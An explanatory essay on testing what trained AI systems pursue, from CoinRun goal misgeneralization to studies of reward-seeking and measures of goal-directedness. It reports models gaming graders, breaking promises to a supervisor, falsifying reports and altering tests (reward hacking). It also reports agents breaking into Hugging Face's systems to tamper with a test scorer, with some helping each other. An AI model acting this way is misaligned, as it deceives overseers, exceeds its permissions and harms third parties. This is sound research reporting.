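We can test what a trained system pursues by separating things that always went together in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this with CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers then placed it randomly, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

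The reward was for the coin alone, but running to the end earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward did not favour either behaviour. As with the loss that was zero whenever two parameters added up to 3, something other than the target determined which of the equally good solutions training produced. Langosco and colleagues suggest that moving right was easier to learn. When they put the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of training levels, the agent went for the coin much more often in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the main result and found that scattering coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough to make an agent pursue coins placed anywhere.

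Agents in other games learned other substitute goals. One agent, trained in a maze where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, still went to that corner after the researchers moved the cheese. Another, which had learned to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time.

In the most revealing game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless and collecting them wasted time. Keys had gained value because they opened chests, much as in the Q-learning example, and the agent kept collecting them even when they no longer helped. A rat does something similar when it works for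 saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories.

It's still not certain what goals these agents learned. The coin agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, although further experiments favoured the simpler description that it was moving right. It also hit the coin somewhat more often than an agent that couldn't see coins, so it had not learned to ignore coins completely. The actor, which chooses the moves, had learned to go right, while the critic, which estimates future reward, had learned to value a particular place. So a single system may not have a single substitute goal.

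These agents were small networks with no information about anything outside their games. They show that a system can remain competent while pursuing something other than its training target. But they couldn't have pursued a high score as such, because they had no representation of being scored.

### Testing whether models pursue a score

A language model can have that idea, so researchers have begun to test whether it affects what the model does. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for reward-seeking, which it defines as the extent to which a model's beliefs about what its grader rewards affect its behaviour. The grader is the automatic process that scores the model's work.

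The test resembles outcome devaluation in rats. Højmark and colleagues changed a model's beliefs outside the task by training it to predict thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. The documents described what the grader liked but never showed a model acting on that information. The researchers then observed the model on a task. Outcome devaluation changes how much an outcome is worth to the rat, whereas this training changes which action the model expects to produce the outcome, but neither change would affect a pure habit.

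The researchers first changed only one belief at a time, but this didn't work. They had built a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then trained it on documents in which European law favoured a certain style of code. The model inferred that the leadership must want to follow the law, and adopted that style. To prevent such inferences, the researchers gave one copy of the model the belief that the grader liked one style and users liked the opposite, and gave another copy the reverse belief. If both copies write in the style they believe the grader likes, concern for users can't explain it.

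They applied this to versions of OpenAI's model o3 saved at four points during a reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models' tendency to side with the grader grew during training. Their tendency to favor one authority over another changed comparatively little when the conflict didn't involve the grader, such as when users disagreed with the company's leadership. So the models had not simply become better at absorbing documents or more deferential to authority in general.

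The clearest result came from a task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the work only by using it. These are the percentages of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Saved version | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40 | 24 |
| Late in the run | 87 | 9 |

The late version did what the grader preferred. If its only goal had been to finish the work, it would have broken its promise whatever the grader preferred. In the documents, the company's leadership always had the opposite preference to the grader, so a model whose goal was to do what its developers wanted would have acted against the grader's preference. A second task, which gave the model an incentive to falsify a report, produced a similar pattern.

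Højmark and colleagues also tested models that another team had trained on programming tasks whose tests could be cheated. Those models had learned to alter the tests instead of solving the problems, which researchers call reward hacking. In the trained version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, code style shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original. In the trained version of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, the shift was 15 points, compared with 2. Learning only to alter tests should not make a model's code style depend more on what the grader likes, so training that rewards cheating seems to teach something more general.

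To check their method, the researchers built a model meant to please graders by using supervised learning on examples of that behaviour. It followed the grader strongly, shifting by 81 points on short tasks where the grader's taste conflicted with users'. This is awkward for Butlin, because the model got its extra concern for graders from imitation rather than reward. If the same concern counts as a goal when it comes from reinforcement learning, it is hard to see why it shouldn't count here.

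The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. On some of the more realistic programming exercises, the evidence of an increase was mixed. The test also can't distinguish a model that pursues a high score for its own sake from one that pursues it as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its weights. It also doesn't offer the choice that Turner considers decisive, between reward without the task and the task without reward. But it shows that a model can act on its expectation of what will score well even when it has evidence that its developers want something else. A theory on which reward only builds habits that involve no thought about a grader doesn't explain that.

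Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5, cited by Højmark and colleagues, support the same conclusion. Researchers found patterns of activity inside the model that track whether a training task is easy to cheat. The model's unspoken reasoning about graders increased over training, and when the researchers suppressed its internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. As with the Othello network, this shows that the model was using the representation.

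In the largest incident so far, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking a cybersecurity test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what Greenblatt and two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in about 1,300 transcripts. Agents most often said they joined the attack to learn how the test's scorer worked, so that they could trick or tamper with it.

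That fits reward-seeking better than it fits a wish to solve the assigned problems. But some agents deliberately ended their own runs to help the others learn how the scorer reacted, which an agent that cared only about its own score would not do. Their aim may be better described as getting the whole group to pass the test by any means. The evidence is also indirect. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read the transcripts, and were not confident they would have noticed if it had lied. METR wants companies to investigate what motives lie behind such incidents and how training produced them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

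### Measuring goal-directedness

These tests each look for a particular motive. MacDermott and colleagues offer a general score, which gave 0.69 to a mouse that always went towards the cheese. To calculate it, we first choose a utility function, which says how good each outcome is. For every average utility that a system could achieve, we find the most random way of behaving that achieves it. This gives a range of predictions that assume nothing about the system except how well it does by that utility. We then take whichever prediction fits the system best and compare it with pure chance:

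score = average of [ln(predicted probability of the action taken) − ln(probability of that action by chance)]

Suppose a much simplified version of CoinRun has one fork in each level, the level always ends on the right, and the agent always goes right. If the coin is always on the right too, "reach the end" and "reach the coin" both predict every move, so both score ln 2, or 0.69. If the coin is on each side half the time, "reach the end" still scores 0.69, but "reach the coin" scores 0 because the agent reaches the coin only as often as it would by chance. The score can therefore distinguish the two goals, but only in levels where they conflict.

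MacDermott and colleagues demonstrated their method on small problems, such as an agent crossing a grid, where they could calculate what every way of behaving would achieve. Nobody can do that exactly for a language model working on a long programming task. The method also needs a list of utilities to try. A system that pursues something missing from the list may get a low score, or a high one if what it pursues is correlated with a utility on the list.

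Another odd consequence of the definition is that an agent that always goes away from the coin scores 0.69 for "reach the coin", because the range of predictions includes those for the worst achievable result. The score measures how closely behaviour depends on a utility, so we have to check separately whether the system raises or lowers that utility.

Langosco and colleagues used a related test to distinguish an agent with the wrong goal from one that just fails. They compared two explanations of the agent's behaviour, one in which it tends to maximise some reward and one in which it is a "device" that follows a fixed policy. The agent counts as having the wrong goal if the first explanation fits its movements in new surroundings better, but the agent still earns little of the intended reward. They did the full calculation in a small grid world.

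The comparison depends on how plausible we thought each explanation was beforehand. We can explain any behaviour as the pursuit of some goal, since a stone that lies still does what it would do if it wanted to lie still. We can also describe any system, even a person, as a device if we allow a complicated enough policy. To prefer one explanation, we have to count some rewards as more natural than others, or some policies as simpler.

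*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. It finds conceptual and technical problems in MacDermott and colleagues' definition. It argues that looking for goals inside a network doesn't avoid these problems, because researchers still have to decide which internal states count as goals. It recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting agents.

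This is a stronger form of Taylor's complaint that we read human purposes into the torpedo, and it is partly right. An observer does choose the possible goals, how finely to describe the actions, and which situations to include, but not the result. Someone who thought the CoinRun agent wanted coins would have expected it to turn back for one in the middle of a level, but it generally ran past. Someone who thought the late version of o3 cared most about its developers' wishes would have predicted the wrong choice in most runs. Interpretations that fit behavior in training equally well can make different predictions elsewhere, so an experiment can rule some of them out.

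More than one interpretation of a trained system's goal will always fit the evidence so far, as "move right" and "move to the wall" both did at first. This problem is no worse for trained systems than for rats. An experimenter who devalues the pellets learns that the rat was pressing the lever to get the pellets, but needs another experiment to find out whether it wanted their sweetness or their calories.
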